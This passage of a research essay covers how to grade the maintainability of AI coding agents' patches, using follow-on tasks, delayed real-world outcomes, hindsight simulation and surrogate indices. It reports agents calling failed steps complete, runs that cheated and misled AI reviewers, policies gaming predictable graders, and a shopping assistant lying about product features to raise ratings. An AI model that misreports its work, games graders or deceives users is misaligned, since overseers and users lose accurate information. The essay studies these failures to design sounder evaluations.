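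The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell behind Grok 4.7. Models that look almost equal under one review can evidently be far apart under a more demanding one. But the tasks became larger when the criteria became stricter, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference is due to code quality.

### What a reviewer still has to guess

A reviewer who wants to allow for later costs has to predict them. If *p* is the probability that a certain change will be needed, and *h* is the number of extra hours that the patch would add to it, the expected cost is

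Σ*ph*,

added up over all possible changes. Reading the code gives a fair idea of *h* for the changes that the reviewer thinks of. It says much less about *p*, and nothing about changes that nobody has thought of.

The FrontierCode task about printing warnings shows how much depends on *p*. Claude Opus 4.8's program printed the right text, and its fault would matter only if someone later sent warnings somewhere else. Suppose this has a 5% chance and would then require three extra hours of work. The expected extra work is nine minutes. Doing it properly takes about a minute, so the maintainer's objection is reasonable. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected extra work would be about 11 seconds and the objection would hardly be worth making, but the grader gives zero in both cases.

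Experienced reviewers also miss faults already present in the code. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition made some of these changes because its audits found subtle errors in the merged code. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Other differences may only reflect changes to the task, so the 80% is not an error rate.

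Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were often useful but could be misled by a confident write-up, even when instructed to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. Their ratings sometimes had surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Greenblatt estimated that measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

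An imperfect review is still much better than none for choosing between finished patches. Suppose that 40 of 100 passing patches will be expensive to change, and that a reviewer rejects 70% of those and 10% of the others. That leaves 12 expensive patches and 54 good ones, so the expensive share falls from 40% to 18%. In training, however, the policy can learn to write more patches like the 12 expensive ones the reviewer accepted. If those are also quicker to write, the expensive share may rise again even if the reviewer's standards stay the same.

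Stricter criteria can even conflict with each other. Maintainers usually don't want an agent to rewrite code unrelated to the request, and FrontierCode's limits on scope discourage this. But sometimes the best way to avoid duplicated logic is to reorganise the existing code first, and a grader that favours small patches could penalise this. The maintainer has to decide in advance which files the agent may change, and a limit that allows one good solution may rule out another.

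Some costs also come from several patches together. Suppose ten requests each add one special case to the same function. A reviewer could sensibly approve every patch, because reorganising the function for one more case would take longer than it saves. But after the tenth, nobody can change the function safely. FrontierCode pairs each request with a fixed copy of the program, so it would grade the ten patches separately, and all ten could pass.

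## Grading an output by the work that has to build on it

A reviewer can only guess how much work a patch will add to later changes, but a follow-on task can measure it. The evaluator accepts the first output as it stands, assigns a second task that builds on it, and scores the first output by how the second task goes. This way, a change that might have come up in six months happens the same afternoon.

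For the online shop with the duplicated discount code, the evaluator could ask another agent to change the discount and could then test both the checkout page and the invoice. If the agent overlooks the invoice, the evaluator learns about the duplication before any customer receives a wrong bill.

The agent might also fail because the second task is hard, whatever code it starts from. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the same task goes on a good version of the code. Write *P*(*y*, *t*) for the probability that the follow-on agent completes task *t* starting from output *y*, and *y*₀ for the good version. The penalty for *y* is

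*D*(*y*) = average over *t* of [*P*(*y*₀, *t*) − *P*(*y*, *t*)].

Suppose the agent completes a search feature 80% of the time when it starts from *y*₀ and 60% of the time when it starts from *y*. For an export feature, the rates are 30% and 25%. Starting from *y* lowers the success rate by 20 points on search and only 5 on export, even though export has the lower success rate from *y*. The penalty is the average of the two drops, 12.5 points.

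### One issue, two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made this comparison on a large scale. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into a task with two steps:

1. The researchers take the code from before the benchmark's fix and delete the bodies of a few functions, leaving their names and arguments.
2. A language model reads the original functions and writes a description of what each should do.
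3. An agent fills in the missing functions from the description. The original functions serve as the human version.
4. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails every test for the benchmark's issue.
5. The same agent then tries to fix the issue twice, once starting from the human version and once from its own.
6. The benchmark's usual tests decide whether each attempt succeeded.

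Step 4 ensures that the two versions perform equally on the existing tests. It also removes versions in which the agent has already fixed the issue by accident. Any difference in the results should then come from who wrote the functions.

The researchers started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks available for all four models. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on its own version.

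| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop was GLM's on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Three results were gains instead, and one showed no difference. On the two small benchmarks, a difference can come from only one or two tasks. Claude's gain on FeatBench comes from one task, and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points comes from two. On the two larger benchmarks, GPT-5 did about equally well from either version, so not every model showed the effect. Averaged over the models, the drop was largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

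Across all the tasks each model attempted, including those not shared by the others, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only from the human version in 292 of these (64.3%) and only from its own version in 162 (35.7%). If authorship made no difference, we would expect about 227 of each, with a standard deviation of about 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though several models often attempted the same task. The net difference is 130 cases out of about 2,500 comparisons, or roughly five percentage points.

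The researchers ran each condition only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical code. Many of the 454 cases may be due to this chance variation. The study is good evidence of an average difference, but it can't show that any particular agent-written function caused a later failure.

### What complexity measures missed

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would succeed when the outcomes differed. They measured each version's complexity in four standard ways: the number of independent paths through a function, its nesting depth, the number of operators and operands, and the number of statements. None of the four, measured on the restored functions, helped predict the result. A one-unit difference changed the odds by at most 8%, and no estimate was close to statistical significance.

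The clearest predictor in the restored code was whether the agent's version handled unusual inputs or errors differently from the human one. When it did, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). This outcome was also more common on easier tasks, and when the agent wrote more code for the fix on its own version than on the human one. But all the features together explained only a small part of the variation in outcomes.

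Complexity measures count branches and statements, so a change in error handling barely affects them. For example, in a C program that manages a cluster of servers, the original function stops and reports a failure. The agent's version looks for certain words in the error message and, if it finds them, prints the error and carries on. In a web interface, an agent added a setting that disabled a menu option. When it later added a second option, it copied the setting, and all nine tests for the issue failed because a dialog never opened.

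In both examples, the agent's first version already behaved differently from the original, and the existing tests had missed it. The follow-on task exposed this fault, which is useful when testing a grader, but the fault was not really that the code was hard to change. CodeThread's main result therefore mixes untested behaviour with maintainability in the usual sense.

A model judge examined 262 cases in which the human version won and the agent's version differed from it in more than style. The difference was still fully present after the fix in 85.9% of these cases, but the judge traced the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%). Those 54 cases could account for up to two-fifths of the net gap of 130, if most of the other failures were chance results that could favor either version. The cause of the rest of the gap has not been established.

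The human version may also have had an unfair advantage. Developers wrote the benchmark's fix and tests for that version, so the tests may depend on behaviour that the issue never mentions. A model that remembers the published fix from its training data could apply it more easily to the original code. Flaws in the generated descriptions may have contributed to the gap too. In the study's example, the description lists an error that the function should raise for incompatible inputs, but none of the implementation steps includes such a check. An agent that followed the description might add error handling that the original never had. A third version, written by a programmer who had never seen the original, would show how much of the gap comes from advantages like these.

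In another way, the design may understate the problem. The agent filled in functions whose names, arguments and locations were fixed, so it had little opportunity to put logic in the wrong module or duplicate it across a program, which are the faults *Needle in the Repo* tests for. The results also come mostly from 2025 models. No human did the later task, so the results don't show how hard a programmer would find it to build on the same code.

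### Long chains on the agent's own code

Developers usually ask for more than one change, and damage could build up over a long series. To study this, Zeng and colleagues ran Multi-step SWE, the benchmark whose verifiers they had attacked and repaired during development. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, 574 steps in all. Each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent updates an interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.1 to 5.5. In another, it upgrades a web application through successive releases of its framework.

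Each step is a request that could occupy an agent for two to four hours. A hidden verifier passes or fails the agent's work on each step, and in most tasks it also retests behaviour from earlier steps. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Nine models made four attempts at each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved the task in only 18.5% of attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 in which the agent had to follow a standard or tool through successive versions.

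Results depended strongly on what had happened just before. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. It is tempting to attribute the difference to bad code inherited from the failed step. But differences in skill alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 40% of tasks suit a model, which passes each of their steps 75% of the time, and that it passes the steps of all other tasks 5% of the time. Suppose also that no step affects the next. The pass rate after a passed step is then

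(0.4 × 0.75² + 0.6 × 0.05²) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 69%,

and the same calculation gives 15% after a failed step. These are almost the observed figures, without any inherited damage.

Inherited damage probably contributes. If an agent breaks a feature, any later step whose verifier retests that feature fails until somebody repairs it. Agents also often failed to notice that their work was unfinished. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report called the step complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement, so a developer who trusted the report would have requested the next change on top of broken code.

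The solve rate is a fair measure of how well an agent handles a long project, where both the agent's skill and flaws in the earlier code matter. But it can't show how much of a failure at step 6 comes from the code written in steps 1 to 5. CodeThread comes closer to separating the effects of skill and earlier code because the same agent attempts the same issue from two starting points. Zeng and colleagues propose a similar comparison as future work, in which each step would start from the reference solution to the previous steps.

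### What other sequential benchmarks hold fixed

Two earlier benchmarks include such a comparison. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) had agents do the same tasks both in sequence and separately, starting from the project's own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied only sequences but measured other aspects of how the code develops.

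| Benchmark | What is fixed | What carries over between tasks | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones from seven projects | Code and the agent's working history | Required features added and existing tests broken |
| SWE-STEPS | The order of real change requests | Code and conversation | Share of requests completed |
| SlopCodeBench | 36 handwritten series of requests | Code only | Old and new tests, concentrated complexity, redundant code |
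| SWE-CI | The final version to reach | Code | Progress towards that version, with more weight on later rounds |

The drops in the first two benchmarks are much larger than CodeThread's. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's own code, but no agent scored above 38.03% when working through the milestones in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1% on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but did not repair what they had broken. One uncorrected mistake can lower the scores of many later milestones, so the drop does not measure how much harder each new feature became.

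In SWE-STEPS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.25% of the requests when they were given separately and 43.75% in sequence, but the agent kept its conversation between requests in the sequence. A model that reviewed the 45 failures attributed 20 of them to the agent working on an earlier request again. In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in a function that reads JSON data. It saw leftover test results from an earlier request, decided that those tests described the current task, and rewrote the wrong feature. Because such failures come from the agent's memory of the task rather than from the code, the drop of 22.5 points overstates the effect of inherited code.

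SlopCodeBench avoids this confusion by starting every request with a fresh conversation. The requests specify only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design. In one series, the agent first builds a search tool for Python files. Later requests add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version then has to rewrite much more of it than one that put the language handling in a separate part.

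The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all tests after 14.8% of the 196 requests. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests from earlier requests, the figure was 28.1%. Nearly half of the versions that handled the new request correctly therefore failed a test from an earlier one. Comparing the two figures is a simple way to separate new mistakes from old ones, although it cannot show whether the old code made the new request harder.

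The same study gives a reason for caution about static measures of quality. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid needlessly long and complicated code, the share of complexity concentrated in very complex functions fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and redundant code also decreased. But the share of requests after which all tests passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instructions may have distracted the model from correctness, and the drop amounts to only 11 requests. Still, code that looked better on these measures did not make the later work more successful, which fits CodeThread's finding that complexity had little predictive value.

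In SWE-CI, the agents work towards a later version of a real project, on average 233 days ahead. In each round, one agent examines the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and another implements them. With *aᵢ* for the progress after round *i*, the score is

*e* = Σγ^*i* *aᵢ* / Σγ^*i*.

Progress is 0 for the starting code and 1 for the target, and it becomes negative if the agents break more tests than they fix. A value of γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. A project that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4 both score 0.5 with γ = 1. With γ = 2, they score 0.63 and 0.46.

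Chen and colleagues treat a high score in later rounds as a sign of maintainable code, but an agent that started slowly and then worked competently would also get one. The requirements also depend on the errors left in each agent's code, so two agents soon face different tasks. The number of passing tests that an agent breaks is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models broke at least one in more than three-quarters of the projects.

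### Who should do the later task

The result of a follow-on task depends on the agent that does it, sometimes more than on the code. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested how five recent models continue flawed work. An earlier agent had declared each task finished, but the code still failed hidden tests. The new agent received the same request and the unfinished code, with no warning of the flaws. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests, success rates were between 20.6 and 53.5 percentage points lower than when the same agents started from clean code, and the ranking of the agents reversed.

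The agents tended to leave faults in the code they received. In 58.9% to 88.2% of their failed runs on DeepSWE, they submitted code that failed exactly the same tests as the code they had received, although they passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. This experiment repeats the original request, so it doesn't measure how easily someone can extend the code. But it shows that the penalty for inheriting the same work can be more than twice as large for one agent as for another.

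An evaluator should give all candidate outputs to the same follow-on agent so that the comparison is fair, and preferably repeat the test with a few other agents. If an agent completes every follow-on task, or none, the test shows no difference between the outputs. The test is most informative when the agent succeeds about half the time building on the reference version.

The follow-on agent should also sometimes be a different model from the one that wrote the first output. In CodeThread each model extended its own code, so GPT-5's small penalty on the larger benchmarks could mean that it writes code that is easy to build on, or that it copes well with code that isn't. Having Claude extend GPT-5's functions, and GPT-5 extend Claude's, would help distinguish these explanations.

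If people will maintain the real code, an evaluator should have programmers do at least a sample of the later tasks, since people may struggle with a 900-line function that an agent handles easily. Patel and colleagues left out human follow-on work because they would have had to recruit many developers, whose familiarity with each project would have varied. With a small sample, an evaluator could randomly assign each programmer one version of each program, so that nobody sees the same task twice.

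The follow-on agent should receive only the code and the new request, without the first agent's conversation, report or score. Otherwise, a confident summary could influence the result, or the agent could confuse the two tasks, as happened in SWE-STEPS.

### How many tasks and how many runs

With one follow-on task and one run, luck can easily decide the outcome. Suppose that an agent succeeds about half the time and the evaluator makes *n* independent runs from each version. The standard error of the difference in success rates is

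√(0.5 / *n*).

With 20 runs from each version, only differences of about 32 percentage points or more would stand out clearly. Detecting a five-point difference, like CodeThread's average, takes about 800 runs from each version. An evaluator can reach that number by testing many outputs from the same policy once or twice each, but would seldom run that many tests on a single patch.

Running one task 20 times also reveals less than running five tasks four times each, because repeating a task can't show whether the code is hard to change in other ways. For the shop, all 20 runs might change the discount and expose the duplicated calculation, but none would show what happens when someone adds a second currency.

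The time needed to run follow-on tasks limits how the method can help in training. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step in Multi-step SWE. At that rate, 20 runs on one patch take 15 hours of agent time, and a training run may produce many thousands of patches. Smaller follow-on tasks take less time, but they may not touch the part of the code that matters. It makes more sense to run follow-on tasks on a random sample of outputs that the ordinary grader passed, and use the results to improve that grader. The evaluator can run the reference version once and reuse its results for every candidate.

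Recording effort as well as outcome makes each run more informative. If an agent completes the change from both versions but needs three times as many tokens from one, a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show the difference. The patches that added six hours and one hour to every later change would get the same grade if the programmers eventually succeeded each time. Effort is only comparable between runs that end in correct code, because an agent that gives up early also uses few tokens.

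When an output has a large penalty, the evaluator can look for the cause by correcting one suspected fault and repeating the follow-on task. In the cluster program, the evaluator would restore the original failure report and leave the rest of the agent's function alone. If the later fix then succeeds much more often, the agent's change to the error handling was responsible for the penalty. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of why a test failed, and it shows what the ordinary grader should check.

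### Follow-on tasks that a policy can predict

Scoring outputs by later work creates a new grader, and a policy can learn to exploit its weak points too. The simplest way is to do the later task in advance. If every request for a search tool is followed by a request for more languages, the policy can add the languages the first time, whether or not the user wants them. CodeThread's filter removes versions that already pass the tests for the later issue, but not versions that only prepare for it.

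Suppose that ten kinds of change are equally likely in practice, and that a follow-on agent completes each of them 40% of the time. The grader always uses the same two. The policy learns to add special preparations for those two, which raises their success rate to 90%, but the additional code makes the other eight harder and lowers theirs to 25%. The grader's score rises from 40% to 90%, while the average over all ten kinds falls to

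0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38%.

The code has become slightly harder to change overall, and every follow-on task in the grader suggests the opposite.

Hiding the later task helps only if the model can't guess it. The steps in Multi-step SWE follow public version histories, so a model that builds an interpreter for Lua 5.1 can easily guess that version 5.2 comes next, and may remember what changed in it. A high score on such a series is therefore weak evidence that the code could handle an unexpected change, although planning for a known future version is good engineering.

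Drawing the follow-on task at random from many kinds of change makes it less useful to prepare for only a few. In the example with ten kinds, preparing for two would help on only a fifth of the draws and hurt on the rest. The evaluator should also keep some kinds out of training. If training includes changes to data formats but not changes to permissions, and the penalty shrinks only for data formats, the policy has learned to prepare for particular tasks.

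Even with random sampling, the test has another distortion because every output gets a follow-on task, whereas real code often needs no further change. Suppose a flexible design takes two extra hours to write and saves five hours if a certain change is needed, which happens 10% of the time. The expected saving is half an hour, less than the two extra hours, so the simple design is better. In a test that always requires the change, the flexible design appears to save three hours overall, and training on that result would reward elaborate preparation for changes that are seldom needed.

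The evaluator can correct for this by counting the hours spent on the first task and weighting the hours for each follow-on task by how often that kind of change occurs. The weights should also account for cases where nothing changes. An experiment can measure the hours, but the frequencies have to come from records of what happened to real code after people merged it.

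## Waiting for real outcomes and revising the score

Follow-on tasks simulate the passage of time, but an evaluator can also wait and see what really happens to an output. Real use includes changes that nobody thought to test, and each kind of change comes up as often as people need it. Waiting can take months, and the results are harder to interpret than an experiment's, so it makes sense to follow only a sample of outputs.

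A delayed assessment has two stages. When each output is delivered, the grader gives it a provisional score, which the developer uses as usual. The evaluator then draws a random sample of outputs and sets a date and a list of measures for assessing them. On that date, each sampled output gets a revised score, and the evaluator uses the differences between the two scores to correct the grader.

### What to record

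| Step | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Delivery | The request, the output, the code it started from, the versions of the model and the grader, the provisional score and the grader's reasons |
| Sampling | Each output's chance of selection, the assessment date, the measures, and the rule for outcomes that go missing |
| Waiting | How often the code runs, and every later change to it, with its author, purpose and working time |
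| Assessment | The result on each measure, the revised score, and the reason for any missing result |
| Correction | The likely cause of each large difference, the repair to the grader, and the new scores of saved outputs |

Suppose 1,000 patches have an average provisional score of 0.90, and revising the scores of a random 100 lowers them by 0.25 on average. The estimated average revised score for all 1,000 is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of this estimate is 0.4 / √100 = 0.04.

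Revising the scores of 100 sampled patches corrects the average but doesn't identify which of the other 900 patches are overrated. To find those, the evaluator looks for what the overrated patches in the sample have in common. If 18 of the 30 patches that lost the most points suppress errors, compared with 7 of the other 70, the grader probably needs a check for suppressed errors, which the evaluator can run on all 1,000 patches. A pattern in 30 patches may be a coincidence, so it is safer to look for patterns in one half of the sample and test the new check on the other half.

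The evaluator should choose the date and the measures before seeing any outcomes, because someone who can choose among enough dates and measures afterward can find some support for almost any conclusion. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), for example, set out in advance the questions and design of a trial, described below, in which developers inherit other people's code.

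### Reverts and bug fixes

A revert undoes a whole change, so reverts are the clearest sign that maintainers regret accepting a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents with those from humans. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. However, developers usually review Codex's work before opening a pull request, so the rate may leave out many bad patches that they had already discarded.

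Counting reverts misses faults that someone fixes without undoing the patch, and it includes good patches that a project dropped because its plans changed. Reverts are also rare, which makes estimates imprecise. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, estimated that reverts removed agent-written lines at 1.42 times the rate for human-written lines, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 3.54.

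Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later changes of any kind affected agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates (a ratio of 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45). Corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, affected agent-written lines at 1.49 times the human rate (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

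A bug fix can change a line that was never wrong, for instance because a function it calls now needs another argument. People also find more bugs in heavily used code, and bugs that nobody has found leave the code's score too high. Finally, someone has to decide which changes are bug fixes, usually from the short message with each one.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and found that the result on corrective changes depended on how the changes were labelled. Labels from keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Labels from language models agreed better (0.69 to 0.72), about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed closely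 with one author's on 100 changes (0.94). The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore plausible, but not yet firmly established.

In earlier work, Rahman and colleagues used keyword rules that mislabelled many code changes. The rules counted security work as preventive maintenance and searched for "auth", which also occurs in the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their changes. The rules labelled 29.7% of agent changes and 18.8% of human changes as preventive. When they matched only whole words, the shares fell to 3.9% and 3.5%.

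### Rewritten lines

A simpler measure is the share of added lines that are still unchanged after some time. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) computed it for the merged changes among about 110,000 pull requests opened between June and August 2025. They compared each change with versions of the code from up to three days, one week and three weeks later. People and other agents rewrote agent code more than human code, but the differences were small.

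The two groups came from different kinds of projects. About 75% of the Codex pull requests were in projects that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, compared with 40.5% of the human ones. Someone working alone on a new program may rewrite all of it several times in a week, whether Codex or a person wrote the first version.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing agent and human code within the same project. The study followed 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. One group of agents, mainly Copilot and Codex, worked under a developer's supervision. When each pull request counted equally, people changed this group's lines at 0.76 times the rate of human-written lines. For Devin, which works more independently, the ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference.

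The study uses an invented project to show why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers weighted every line equally in their real data, the difference between agent and human code was no longer statistically significant.

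In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers ran 88 analyses that combined different reasonable choices. For the supervised agents, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, when each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that its lines changed sooner than human ones. But a single change can delete thousands of lines. When the researchers allowed for lines from the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

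The result also depends on when the code is assessed. In the first 14 days, lines written by agents and humans changed at nearly the same rate. By the end of the year, with each pull request weighted equally, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed. An evaluator who stopped after two weeks would have missed most of the changes and the difference between the groups.

Even a careful count of rewritten lines is a poor score by itself. People rewrite code because it is broken, but also because it is useful and they want it to do more. The count can help an evaluator find patches worth examining, but the revised score should depend on why the lines changed and how much work the changes took.

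### Code that nobody changes

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (May 2026), Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 508 files created by agents with 508 files created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes. They also received fewer bug fixes, 181 compared with 284 for the human files. People made 83% of all the changes to the agents' files.

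Sawada and colleagues read this mainly as a sign that agents' files need less maintenance, but they also suggest that developers may avoid the files because they are hard to understand, or that the files may not be in active use. The difference also shrinks over time. Over the whole period, at least six months for each file, the agents' files received only 9% fewer changes than the human files (1,543 versus 1,695).

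Suppose an agent writes an online shop's discount function so confusingly that nobody dares to change it. Over six months, programmers add three functions elsewhere that adjust its result. The file with the discount function has a perfect maintenance record, and all the extra work appears in other files.

An evaluator can check how often code is used more easily than whether programmers avoid it. A function that has run 50 times without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 6% (3/50, with 95% confidence), so one that needed two fixes in 100,000 runs may be far more reliable. To detect avoidance, the evaluator can look for later code that works around the output, or time programmers as they make a change inside the file.

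The study's result may not contradict Xia and Miller's. A file usually contains lines from several authors, so a bug fix in a human-created file may correct something an agent added later. Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex because they could not identify its work from the name attached to each change. Neither study measured how often the code ran.

### How long the next change takes

Working time is the most direct measure of maintainability, but it varies greatly between people. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a controlled trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, about half of them added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

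The median time was 136 minutes for those who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the trial provides no good evidence of a difference. Code quality ratings from an automatic tool didn't differ significantly either.

The trial does not rule out an effect of AI assistance on maintainability. Its second phase had 75 developers instead of the planned 128, which gave it about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Participants in the first phase worked in the way they preferred, so the trial also compares the code of two different groups of people.

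Time was hard to measure because many participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many clock readings with the participants' own estimates. One developer spent 12 to 16 hours learning the current tools before starting, which the researchers did not count, and about 13 more hours doing the task and tidying the code. That total reflects the developer's experience and ambition more than the inherited code.

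The trial took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that completed code or answered questions. No participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so the result is weak evidence about agent-written patches. Each solution also received only one further change, so problems had little time to accumulate.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a larger comparison of human and agent code. Despite its title, the paper reports no results. Agents will redo bug fixes and features that people completed before 2021, and the researchers will compare both versions using automatic measures of quality. They will not measure how long people take to work with the agents' code, and in the CodeThread experiments standard complexity measures did not predict which version was easier to build on.

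### Showing raters the consequences first

Hindsight simulation can shorten the wait by showing a rater a simulated consequence before they judge the output. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied it with shopping assistants in *RLHS*. A rater who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

Suppose that a television has a 20% chance of meeting a customer's needs, and that buying it is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant falsely assures the customer that it is suitable, which raises the customer's estimate to 90%. The customer expects

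0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

but on average gets

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

An honest answer would have led the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer when rated immediately, but lower when rated after the outcome.

In Liang and colleagues' method, a language model plays a customer who talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. The customer rates the conversation only after a simulation shows whether the product meets the requirement. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant cannot improve it by exaggerating. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, false claims won't make its errors more favourable.

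The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on simulated ratings for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' choices fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together.

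The researchers then tested the shopping assistants with 200 people, each of whom used one of the two models. The value of a purchase was −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
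| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows almost no difference, so a grader based on immediate ratings would have considered the two assistants equally good.

Hindsight simulation was easy to do well here because a table of product features determined whether the customer had made a good choice. For a patch, the simulator would have to generate a later request, such as a new discount, and predict how a programmer would cope with it. It would also have to read the patch, so its prediction would no longer be independent of the output. A reassuring comment in the code might lead it to predict as though the discount appeared in only one place. Removing comments and withholding the agent's report would help, but a simulator for code is still a model judge that a policy can learn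 to exploit. The evaluator should compare the simulator's predictions with real outcomes from the delayed sample.

### Predicting the outcome from early measures

A surrogate index predicts a long-term outcome from several early measures. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the method for experiments whose results take years to arrive. For code, the early measures could be bug reports, changed lines and working time in the first month, and the outcome could be the hours of maintenance over two years. With *S* for the early measures, *X* for what the evaluator knew beforehand, such as the size of the project, and *Y* for the outcome, the index is

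index(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

the average outcome of earlier cases with the same *S* and *X*. The evaluator estimates it from old patches whose two years have passed, then applies it to new patches after one month.

To estimate the effect of a change, such as replacing one policy with another, the method needs three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- Unconfoundedness: once *X* is taken into account, nothing that affects the results also influences which policy handles a task. Random assignment ensures this.
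- Surrogacy: once *S* and *X* are known, knowing which policy wrote the patch does not improve the prediction of *Y*.
- Comparability: the relationship between the early measures and the outcome is the same for the old patches and the new ones.

The second assumption is the most demanding because it requires the early measures to capture everything about the policy that affects later costs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the assumption can fail even when they do, if a hidden factor influences both the early measures and the outcome. For patches, the number of people using a feature could be such a factor, since more users report more bugs early on and ask for more changes later.

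Companies have tested the method against outcomes they later observed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates of a treatment's effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the true figures. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more tests, each shorter, probably outweighed the loss of reliability.

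Some methods called surrogate indexes lack this support. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners also use the term for simple shortcuts, such as multiplying a short-term effect by a fixed factor. A developer who multiplied the first month's bug fixes by 24 to predict the two-year total would be using this kind of shortcut.

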